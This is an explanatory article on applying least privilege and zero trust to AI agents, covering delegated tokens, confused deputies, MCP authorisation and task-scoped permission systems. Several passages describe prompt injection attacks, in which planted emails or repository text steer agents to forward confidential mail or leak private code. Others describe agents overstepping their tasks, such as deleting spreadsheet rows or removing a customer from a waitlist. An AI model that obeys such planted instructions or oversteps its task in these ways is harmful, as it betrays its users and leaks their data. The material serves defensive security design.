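# Least privilege and zero trust for AI agents, and how convenient workarounds defeat them

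## What least privilege and zero trust require, and why AI agents strain them

In computer security, least privilege means that a program or person has only the authority their task needs, and only while they need it. Zero trust means that a system checks every request against policy, regardless of where it comes from or whether an earlier request was approved. Security engineers developed both principles for employees and ordinary software, and organisations now apply them to AI agents, which choose their own actions. Both principles require checks that take time and interrupt work, and people who find them too disruptive approve everything, grant broad access or switch the protection off.

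### An agent, its tools and its authority

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools, with some authority to act on real systems. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a mailbox search or a database query. The model writes a structured request, the host software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks its next step. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for evidence on how to secure agent systems. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that equips the model with tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a research review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), counts reading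 as well as writing among the actions that need permission.

For example, a worker might ask an AI office assistant to find this month's supplier invoices and enter the amounts in the budget spreadsheet. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens a dozen messages, reads the attachments and adds rows to the spreadsheet. At each step it presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use certain permissions.

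The assistant's authority is the set of operations it can cause to happen, directly or through a credential or tool. That set often includes much more than the job requires. The mail token may also permit sending and deleting, and the file token may cover the whole shared drive. Telling the model never to delete anything doesn't reduce its authority, because the delete operation still works if the model calls it. The assistant can also have authority through other programs. If it can edit a script that a server runs every night, it can do whatever that script can do.

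### Least privilege and its companion principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the invoice task, that means permissions to read this month's mail and write to one spreadsheet that expire when the job is done.

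Let *A* be the set of operations an agent can cause and *N* the set its task needs. Least privilege requires *A* = *N*. Operations in *A* but not in *N* are over-privilege. If part of *N* is missing from *A*, the task fails, and somebody then has a reason to grant broader permissions. Administrators seldom match the two sets exactly even for ordinary software, because they can't predict every file a program will open and operating systems often offer only coarse permissions.

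Several of the other principles matter for agents. Under *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses a request unless a rule allows it. If the rules omit an action that a user needs, the user notices the refusal and reports it. If the system instead allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions, an omission from that list might go unnoticed until an attacker used it.

*Complete mediation* requires checking every access to every object, so a single check at login is not enough. *Separation of privilege* calls for two keys even where one might be enough. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, and it can serve as the second key if the person reviews the action.

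The principle most relevant to workarounds is *psychological acceptability*. Protection has to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their own idea of what they are protecting, or they will misapply it. On a course page, the computer scientist Matt Bishop put the standard more sharply, saying that a protection mechanism should be at least as easy to use as not to use (Bishop, 2000). This is a demanding test. A control that asks for a click at every file fails it if another setting allows all files at once.

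Saltzer and Schroeder listed these principles together, but they can conflict. Complete mediation adds many checks. People don't much mind the checks that software performs, but the ones they have to perform themselves reduce psychological acceptability. Research on user behaviour has since examined this conflict.

### What zero trust adds

Older corporate networks put their defences at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone who had logged in could reach many systems. An attacker who got past the edge could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against this design in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust".

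*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender treats as already compromised. It compares the older design to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

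Their seven tenets, in shortened form, are these:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a position on its own network earns no trust.
3. The system grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy decides, drawing on the requester's identity, the state of the device, and circumstances such as the time or unusual behaviour.
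5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding whether they may) come before access, and the system may repeat them during it.
7. The organisation collects data on its assets, traffic and access requests and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that few strategies may meet in pure form. They allow the check on a requester to have happened "sometime recently", and they say the policy for repeating checks should balance security against availability, usability and cost. Writing in 2020 about systems whose users were mostly people, they also name users' experience of zero trust as a gap in knowledge.

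Least privilege concerns how much access a requester gets, while zero trust concerns when and how the system checks that access. The two are easy to confuse because the definition of zero trust includes the words "least privilege", but an organisation can have either one without much of the other. Suppose the mail assistant holds a token for a single folder that is valid for a year and never re-examined. The grant is small, but it is standing access, meaning authority that stays in force between tasks. Now suppose every call the assistant makes passes through a gateway whose policy allows any employee's assistant to open any file. The gateway checks every call, but the checks don't restrict which files the assistant can open. Rose and colleagues apply zero trust checks to applications and other non-human requesters as well as to people.

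### Blast radius and prompt injection

Blast radius is the most damage that a mistaken, hijacked or misbehaving agent could do with the authority it holds, however unlikely that damage is. Two assistants that run the same model can have very different blast radii if their authority differs. An assistant that can read only one folder of invoices can at worst misreport or leak them. One with access to the whole mailbox and a web browser can request password resets from other services and follow the links that arrive, which puts the worker's other accounts within reach. Limiting an agent's authority limits the damage whatever the cause. NIST lists several possible causes: hostile data, backdoors planted in a model, and uncompromised models that still pursue the wrong objective. In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security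 agency, and its partner agencies recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent access to an ordinary work mailbox is already hard to reconcile with that advice.

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions planted in what an agent reads steer what it does. Suppose a stranger sends the worker an email that looks like an invoice and contains a line telling any AI assistant to forward the finance director's last ten messages to an outside address. The assistant finds the email while searching for invoices. The worker's request and the stranger's line both reach the model as text, with no fully reliable boundary between commands and material to read. If the model complies, it calls the send tool with the worker's own token. The mail service receives a genuine request from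 an authorised client, and the attacker does not need to steal a password. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. They class it as a variant of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. On their account, an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

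### Why agents strain both principles

An administrator who installs a payroll program can list most of the files it will open, but nobody can do this for an agent in advance, because it works out its steps as it goes. ASD (2026) describes agentic systems as working toward outcomes even when the objectives are loosely defined, adapting to results and in some cases creating subtasks or subagents. In the invoice example, one supplier may have sent a link to a web portal instead of an attachment, so the agent needs a browser and perhaps a login that nobody foresaw.

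There are also many tools an agent might use. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call external tools. In the notation above, someone has to fix *A* before *N* is known. Too narrow a guess stops the agent partway through its task, and too wide a guess leaves it with permissions it never uses. Zero trust has the same problem, because a policy can only handle a request well if its author had some idea it might come.

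Agents also read untrusted text while they hold authority. In a well-built conventional program, the code determines what can happen and outside data only fills in values, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. Narrow permissions reduce this risk but can't always remove it, because some jobs require both untrusted input and the authority to act. An assistant that answers mail, for example, has to read strangers' messages and be able to send its own. Identity checks can also approve a request that an attacker prompted, since the token is real and the device is healthy. Surapani and colleagues argue that a sound access decision must consider where the content behind a request came from as well as whose authority the agent is using.

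Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in ten minutes and a careful person needs 15 seconds to judge each one. The review takes 50 minutes, five times as long as the work. Software can check every call at that pace, so complete mediation is still possible in principle, but the weak point is the human reviewer who must decide the cases the policy cannot. Least privilege has a similar problem, because someone has to widen and narrow the agent's permissions as the task changes, and a busy person will prefer to grant broad permissions once. The remaining option is to let the agent run and review its actions afterwards, which does not help when an action cannot be undone.

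It is debatable how new these problems are. Companies have applied least privilege to staff for decades, even though a new employee's needs are also hard to list in advance and phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick staff into harmful actions, closely resembles prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues accept that none of the underlying principles is new, but they see novelty in the combination of conditions that agents bring. Speed looks like the clearest difference, since a hijacked agent could go through a whole drive before anyone looks, whereas a deceived employee may forward one file. Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents. These are the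 opinions of people who chose to reply, and they don't show whether the adapted controls work.

### Three failures to keep apart

Suppose the office discovers that records are missing after the assistant has been working. This could have happened in three different ways.

- **Too much access granted.** The task needed one spreadsheet, but an administrator issued a token for the whole drive, and a mistake reached a folder that the assistant had no reason to touch.
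- **A control bypassed by a person.** The company had confined the assistant to one file and required approval for anything else. The worker, tired of the prompts, chose a setting that approves everything. A bypass in this sense is a step by which a legitimate user weakens, avoids or switches off a control in order to get work done.
- **An agent exceeding what it was asked to do.** The access was right and the control was on. The worker had asked only for new rows, and the assistant deleted old ones so that the totals would balance, using the write permission it needed for the job.

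ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise puts privilege risks and behaviour risks in separate classes. None of its five classes is named after users who bypass controls.

Real incidents can combine these failures. On 11 August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The assistant did more than its user had asked, but the booking system also let an assistant working for one customer change another customer's place, which looks like over-privilege.

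These problems need different remedies. Narrowing a grant fixes over-privilege, but it doesn't prevent bypass and may encourage it, since every refusal gives the worker another reason to look for a workaround. Neither a well-fitted grant nor a user who leaves every control on will stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs.

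## Giving agents an identity and checking every request

A zero-trust system must identify who is making a request before deciding whether to allow it. For a request from an AI agent, it must identify at least the agent and the person the agent works for. A system that records only one of them will sometimes allow requests it should refuse or attribute actions to the wrong party.

### One tool call from start to finish

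Take the invoice assistant at the moment when it has read a supplier's bill and is about to add a row to the budget spreadsheet. In a zero-trust system the call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a structured request that names the tool, the spreadsheet and the values for the new row. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
2. The host software attaches a credential and sends the request to the spreadsheet service.
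3. A *policy enforcement point*, typically a gateway in front of the service, intercepts the request and confirms that the credential is genuine and current.
4. The enforcement point sends the details to a *policy decision point*, a program that compares them with the organisation's rules and returns an answer.
5. The enforcement point forwards the request or refuses it, and logs the outcome. The model receives the result or the refusal and picks its next step.

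The next call goes through the same steps. Because deciding whether to allow a call is separate from enforcing that decision, an organisation can keep its rules in one place while gateways in front of many services apply them.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven items that bear on whether to allow it: the chain of parties behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the provenance of the content that led to it. Here the chain runs from the worker through her employer to the assistant. A login check covers only part of that chain and none of the other six items. The operation is adding a row, the target is the budget spreadsheet, and the arguments are the supplier's name and the amount. The scope is whatever the worker delegated for this job. The provenance is a problem because the amount came from an attachment that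 a stranger could have written.

The same review treats language models as "unreliable authorization subjects", so a model's decision to call a tool doesn't authorize the call, and the system still has to judge it. A rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can't be relied on to enforce permissions, because a persuasive message may get the model to ignore it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice from Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud company AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They recommend that a policy engine outside the model evaluate every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. They also recommend that the system filter search results by the user's own permissions before the text reaches the model, so the model can't reveal records that the user isn't allowed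 to see.

Every call has to be checked because circumstances change during a session. ASD gives the example of a customer-support agent that includes a scheduling component from another company. The organisation grants broad access at start-up, and the agent then relies on stored approvals. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check, then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a security vendor, argues that existing zero-trust deployments are prone to this problem because they reassess signals about people, such as location and device state, while an agent logs in once and then works through the session without producing a signal that triggers another check. Netskope has an interest in selling the remedy, but ASD's example involves the same weakness.

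### Three ways for an agent to hold authority

The quickest arrangement is to give the assistant the worker's password, or to run it under her account on her laptop. The assistant can then do everything she can do. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes sharing credentials with agents as a common pattern. If forty rows disappear from the spreadsheet, the log shows that her account deleted them. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the vendor Xage Security, points out in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that such a log can't show whether the employee or an agent acted. This matters most in finance and health care, where organisations need to prove who carried out a transaction. Revoking access is also clumsy, because an administrator has to reset the worker's password or suspend her account to stop the assistant.

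With a delegated token, the worker signs in herself and authorises the assistant to act for her. An authorisation service then issues a token that names them both. A service that logs both names can later show that the assistant deleted the rows on her behalf. An administrator can cancel this token without interrupting her work or her colleagues' assistants. Cancellation may not take effect immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry but not whether the issuer has cancelled it, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. Surapani and colleagues therefore rate the revocability of delegated tokens as dependent on the deployment.

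An agent can also have its own account and cryptographic keys, much as an employee does. This suits an agent that works when nobody is signed in, such as one that reconciles invoices overnight. The log identifies the agent exactly, but if twenty people share the agent, the log doesn't show whose request it was carrying out unless the system records that separately. Disabling the account takes one step and stops the agent for all twenty people.

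| How the agent holds authority | What the log shows | What revocation affects |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login | The user, whoever acted | The user and the agent together |
| A delegated token naming both | The user and the agent | One agent's work for one user |
| The agent's own identity alone | The agent, but not who asked | Everyone who uses the agent |

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This is easier inside a company than outside. A bank, for example, has little control over which agent a customer chooses, and if the customer gives the agent her password, the bank may not be able to tell them apart. Standards bodies are in the early stages of developing credentials for consumers' agents, but according to the post, people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also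 the easy one.

The same problem can arise inside companies. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an assistant or script that can call tools but that nobody has registered. It works through a shared key or an employee's existing permissions, so other systems may receive only a generic credential. They warn that heavy registration requirements drive people to build shadow agents, and recommend making registration quick enough that the approved route is easier.

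### The confused deputy

ASD gives a simple example of a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who has no right to it. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates on every machine. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply the latest patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The employee has no permission to delete the logs, but the systems that store them accept the request because it comes from a trusted agent that does.

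Set notation makes the mistake easier to see. Let *G* be the operations that the agent's own identity permits, *U* the operations that the requesting user may perform, and *S* the operations delegated for the present task. If the policy checks only the agent's identity, the agent's authority on any request is the whole of *G*, and anyone who can send it a message can try to use all of it. Giving the agent a stronger identity doesn't help, because the identity was never false. If the policy checks all three, the authority shrinks to

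*A* = *G* ∩ *U* ∩ *S*.

Deleting firewall logs is in *G* but not in *U*, so the system refuses. An IT administrator may have permission to delete logs, but if she asked only for a patch, the deletion is not in *S* because she didn't delegate it.

The intersection can be too strict, since organisations often build deputies to do things that their users can't. For example, an employee with no write access to the payroll database may reasonably ask a personnel agent to change her own bank details, but under the formula the agent could never do it. The policy needs an explicit exception for this one operation on the requester's own record. Administrators have to write many such exceptions, and they may be tempted to skip them and trust the agent's identity instead.

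Excessive trust can also spread between agents. In another of ASD's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates its permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the log entries look normal because a trusted agent made them.

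### Short-lived tokens and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents still use an API key, a long string that a service accepts in place of a login. NIST warns that anyone who has the key can use it, that it usually gives broad access to a service, and that developers often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs. It may also remain valid for months, and attackers have already used stolen agent tokens with long-lived access to reach many companies' data.

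A better token limits what its holder can do. Its scope lists the permitted operations, such as reading files. Its audience names the service that should accept it, so the spreadsheet service will refuse a token issued for the mailbox. It might expire in ten minutes. It can also require proof of possession, where the agent signs each request with a private key that it never sends, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. On 15 September 2026 NIST finalised general guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

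An agent that uses short-lived tokens needs a way to get its first one. Surapani and colleagues suggest two stages. First, the agent gets a basic identity, which proves only that a known program is running in a known environment. Then, when the agent proposes an action, the system checks the user, the policy and the call, and issues authority for that action alone. The basic identity must not give access to anything important, or it becomes another permanent credential. Someone still has to work out which permissions the task needs, and a short expiry doesn't help with that.

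The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, uses this kind of token. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP's main method for authorising agents is OAuth, an established standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to reach the mailbox through an MCP server. The assistant's host software sends the worker to an authorisation server. She signs in there, so the assistant never receives her password, and she approves a list of scopes. The authorisation server then gives the host a token, which the host presents with each call. The MCP server checks the token before it runs the tool.

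This improves on sharing a password, but an OAuth scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive their contents, or that access should end when the job does. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a program request a specific transaction in structured form, though somebody still has to translate the worker's plain-language request into that form. The token also governs only the call from the agent to the MCP server. Surapani and colleagues cite research which found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machine, so a narrow token may give the agent access to a program with broad powers, which can itself become a confused deputy.

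An agent's set of tools can also change. If an administrator connects a payment tool to an assistant that could only read a calendar, the assistant gains authority even though nobody has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its description. MCP also has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that an agent could use it to request a password, which would bring back the shared login that OAuth avoids. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

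### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent often hands part of its work to another agent. The invoice assistant might ask a second agent to read twelve attachments and return the totals. The second agent only needs read access to those files, but the easiest way to set it up is to pass along the assistant's token, which can also edit the spreadsheet.

Authority should shrink at each step, or at least never grow. If *S*₀ is what the worker delegated and *S*ₖ is what the *k*-th agent in the chain holds, the rule is

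*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *S*ₖ.

Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, a type of token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. Macaroons use a keyed hash, HMAC, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from its output. The mail service keeps a secret *K* and issues a token with an identifier and the signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). To add a restriction *c*₁, the assistant calculates *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), and each later restriction uses the previous signature as its key. The assistant might add "read only", then "these twelve files", then "expires at 15:30", and pass on the restrictions with only the last signature.

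The second agent can add restrictions, but it can't remove those already in the token, because that would take an earlier signature, which it doesn't have and can't calculate. When the token comes back, the mail service recalculates the whole chain from *K* and enforces every restriction in it. This only works for restrictions the service can check, such as an expiry time. A mail server can't check whether a request is "only for reconciling invoices".

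Delegation chains also lose information. The assistant summarises the worker's request for the second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the agent's software but not the worker. The tool authenticates the call correctly but cannot check whether the worker authorised it. ASD and its partners want organisations to prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Such a record would help an investigator, but cancelling authority throughout a chain remains difficult, and Surapani and colleagues list it as an open problem.

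Narrow tokens limit what the second agent can do directly, but not what it sends back. If one of the twelve attachments contains hidden instructions, the second agent could include them in its summary, which the assistant reads while it holds wider authority. An attack can therefore reach the assistant even if each token in the chain is narrower than the one before. For this reason, ASD's advice to apply security controls to tool calls and other data entering the system matters even between agents that belong to the same company.

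### When a hijacked agent has valid credentials

Suppose the worker gives her assistant a new job, answering suppliers' questions by email, which requires permission to read her mailbox and to send messages. One supplier's email contains the same planted line as the fake invoice did, and the model forwards the finance director's messages to an outside address. The mail service's checks then go as follows:

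| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine, current and issued for this service? | Yes |
| Did the assistant prove that it holds the right private key? | Yes |
| Is the assistant registered and running unmodified code? | Yes |
| May the worker read these messages and send mail? | Yes |
| Did she delegate reading and sending to the assistant? | Yes |

The service allows the request. The intersection of *G*, *U* and *S* doesn't block it, since the operation is in all three. A short expiry doesn't help either, because the attack happens while the token is in legitimate use. The check on the assistant's code also passes, because the attacker changed only what the model read.

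Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two records. The first traces authority from the worker to the assistant, and the second traces content from the supplier's email through the model to the forwarded messages. Identity checks use only the first record, but the attack is visible in the second.

Rittenhouse and Johnson are more confident about simpler rules. Help Net Security reports that refusing every tool call by default keeps working even when the model misbehaves or the prompt contains an attack. This holds only for calls that no rule permits. An assistant whose job never includes sending mail can't leak the messages by mail, whatever it reads. But the supplier-query assistant has to send mail, so a rule must allow it, and the default refusal doesn't apply to those calls.

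### Checking arguments, data and sequence

Security researchers have also proposed checks on what a request would do. One of these, an argument check, examines the details of the call. For example, the mail service might let the assistant reply only to addresses already in the conversation or on a list of known suppliers, so it would refuse the unknown outside address.

A data check tracks where information came from and where it is going. The system labels the supplier's email as untrusted and the finance director's messages as confidential, and it blocks confidential material from leaving the company when untrusted text may have prompted the request. Labels are hard to maintain once text enters a language model, because the supplier's email could have influenced anything the model writes afterwards. To be safe, the system has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted.

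A sequence check considers calls together. Reading a confidential message and writing to a stranger may each be acceptable, but an agent that has done the first should be refused the second. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in any one agent. The number of calls also matters, because an assistant that opens five thousand supplier records may be copying the database, even though each call looks the same as a routine lookup. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such accumulated access, along with enforcement while an agent runs, as the main unsolved parts of agent authorisation.

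All of these checks take time. For the earlier example of an agent that makes 200 calls in ten minutes, a rule engine that needs 50 milliseconds per call would add ten seconds, which few people would notice. A second language model that takes two seconds to read each request would add six minutes and forty seconds. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest why a team might accept simple rules and resist checks that try to judge meaning. Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to combine identity, delegation and provenance checks at the speed agents work.

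Wrongful refusals are probably a bigger problem than delay. Suppose a check wrongly refuses one legitimate call in a hundred, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a job of 200 calls is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand still leaves an 18 per cent chance. Some of these refusals would be hard to prevent with better engineering. A supplier may write from a new address, or the worker may want the assistant to send confidential figures to the company's outside accountant, which looks very much like a leak.

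Most refusals would also be mistakes, because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million calls are malicious, a check that stops 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses one per cent of legitimate calls would refuse 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate calls. More than 99 per cent of its refusals would be errors. The check would still be valuable because it stops nearly every attack, but workers would learn from experience to look for a way around it.

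One response is to save the strict checks for actions that could do serious harm. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Because existing detection systems may flag an AI coding tool that is working normally, they also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that look for anomalies. The agent would be running during that time. Passing doubtful cases to people shifts the work of checking to them, and NIST warns that users who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

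### What the Five Eyes guidance recommends

Government agencies have taken up many of these ideas in 2026. The joint guidance that ASD published on 1 May came from agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI.

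ASD and its partners recommend that developers give each agent its own keys or certificates, and that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and deny access to any agent not in it. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, with authority for high-impact actions issued only when needed. A central decision point should verify identity and authorisation on each request, and an agent should provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

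The guidance itself doesn't make any of these measures compulsory. The agencies present them as "recommended best practices", and a disclaimer describes the material as general in nature. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), also calls them recommendations in its announcement. The wording of the guidance doesn't support Kovalsky's claim that knowing what an agent can reach is now a "named federal security requirement". He has stronger evidence in an earlier executive order and a White House budget office memorandum on zero trust, which he says already require federal agencies to verify access continuously. Those instructions apply only to US federal agencies, so any obligation on a private company or an Australian hospital would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or its sector's regulations.

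The principle seems to be much more widely accepted than practised. Kovalsky reports a May 2026 survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, in which 78 per cent agreed that zero-trust systems should manage AI agents and tools the same way as other entities. Only 11 per cent said their agency had fully integrated AI into its zero-trust architecture, and 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility of the API traffic through which agents act. Netskope, which sells products in this market, paid for the survey, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates.

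### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, a draft open for comment until 2 April, consisted largely of questions. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove it is authorized to take a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a person's approval. They proposed a project on agents inside enterprises and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, a category that would include the customers' agents that a bank has difficulty with.

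The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed ten design principles that NIST published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to attempt, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

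Biometric Update notes that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of proper delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions (the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer). An organisation that gives its agents identities but postpones the rest would still be exposed to the attack. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so organisations can't buy a complete system today.

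These documents don't bind anyone either. The concept paper leaves each organisation responsible for its own risk assessment. The planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence will build in its laboratories from commercial products. The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The centre still invites comments on a rolling basis, and the page describes the project as a potential one whose scope will depend on the feedback.

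## Fitting permissions to the task

GitHub is a service where developers store code in repositories and discuss problems in threads called issues. A user might ask a coding assistant connected to GitHub to summarise the open issues in one repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that this takes two read-only tools on that repository. If the user connects the assistant using a classic personal access token with GitHub's `repo` scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can reach.

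Anyone can post an issue in a public repository, so the assistant reads text from strangers while it holds these permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading that one public repository would have prevented the leak.

The narrow token fails on the next task, though. If the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the assistant has to change code, but the token only allows reading. The task after that may involve a different repository. The user can create a new token each time, or avoid the repeated work by creating one broad token.

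### The smallest set that still works

Let *T* be the set of available permissions, *M* a subset of *T* that someone might grant, *c*(*M*) its total cost, and *p*(*M*, τ) the probability that the agent completes task τ while holding only *M*. The problem is to

minimise *c*(*M*) subject to *p*(*M*, τ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate the organisation will accept. If every permission costs 1, *c*(*M*) simply counts them. Charging more for deleting than for reading steers the solution away from dangerous permissions.

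An engineer could solve this by hand for the issue summary, but most tasks are harder. A request such as "fix the failing build" doesn't name the files to change. Nobody knows *p* without trying, and 40 tools have 2⁴⁰ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to test. The needs also change as the work proceeds, for example when a build log shows that the fault is in a second repository. The agent therefore needs a series of sets *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on, some larger than the one before. Both legitimate reasons to enlarge the set and an attacker's instructions reach the agent through the text it reads.

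A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose an assistant can find an invoice total in either the mailbox or the accounting system. Permission to read either one is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem by measuring how much of a real permission catalogue follows the pattern in which broader scopes include narrower ones.

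### Choosing scopes and filtering tools

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes MiniScope, a system that authorises tool-calling agents using the scopes OAuth services already offer. MiniScope orders scopes by which ones contain which others, then settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a method for finding the combination of yes-or-no decisions that meets a set of requirements with the lowest total weight. Suppose an assistant has to read and label messages, and the mail service offers scopes for reading (weight 1), labelling (weight 2) and full control of the mailbox (weight 9). The two narrow scopes cover the job with a total weight of 3, so the program selects them. The result depends on weights that somebody has to set, and two combinations may tie. MiniScope also can't grant a permission narrower than the narrowest scope the service offers.

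AgenTRIM, as Surapani and colleagues summarise it, filters the tools available to an agent at each step of its task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives an example of why this helps, in which an agent plans to calculate a total cost and then email the result. During the calculation, the agent should have access to the calculator but not to email, so an instruction injected at that point can't make it send a message.

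Limiting which tools an agent can use at each step doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan in which the agent finds a company report on the web and then emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put harmful text into the report, and the agent may carry it into the email while using only the tools the plan allows, in the right order.

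Another way to keep hostile text from widening an agent's authority is to set the limit before the agent reads any. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents receive their authority from within that ceiling. Instructions injected into the repository therefore can't influence the prediction. But the prediction also can't use information about the task from the repository, so it must either leave a wide margin or sometimes be wrong.

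### Progent: policies that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets permissions grow during a task but treats expanding them differently from narrowing them. Its policies are rules about tool names and arguments, and the system refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

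In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The policy develops like this:

1. The first policy allows a single search, for an email with that sender and subject.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting a message. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
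3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient, and the system applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the system recognises another expansion and asks for approval. If the approver refuses, the agent can't send the email.

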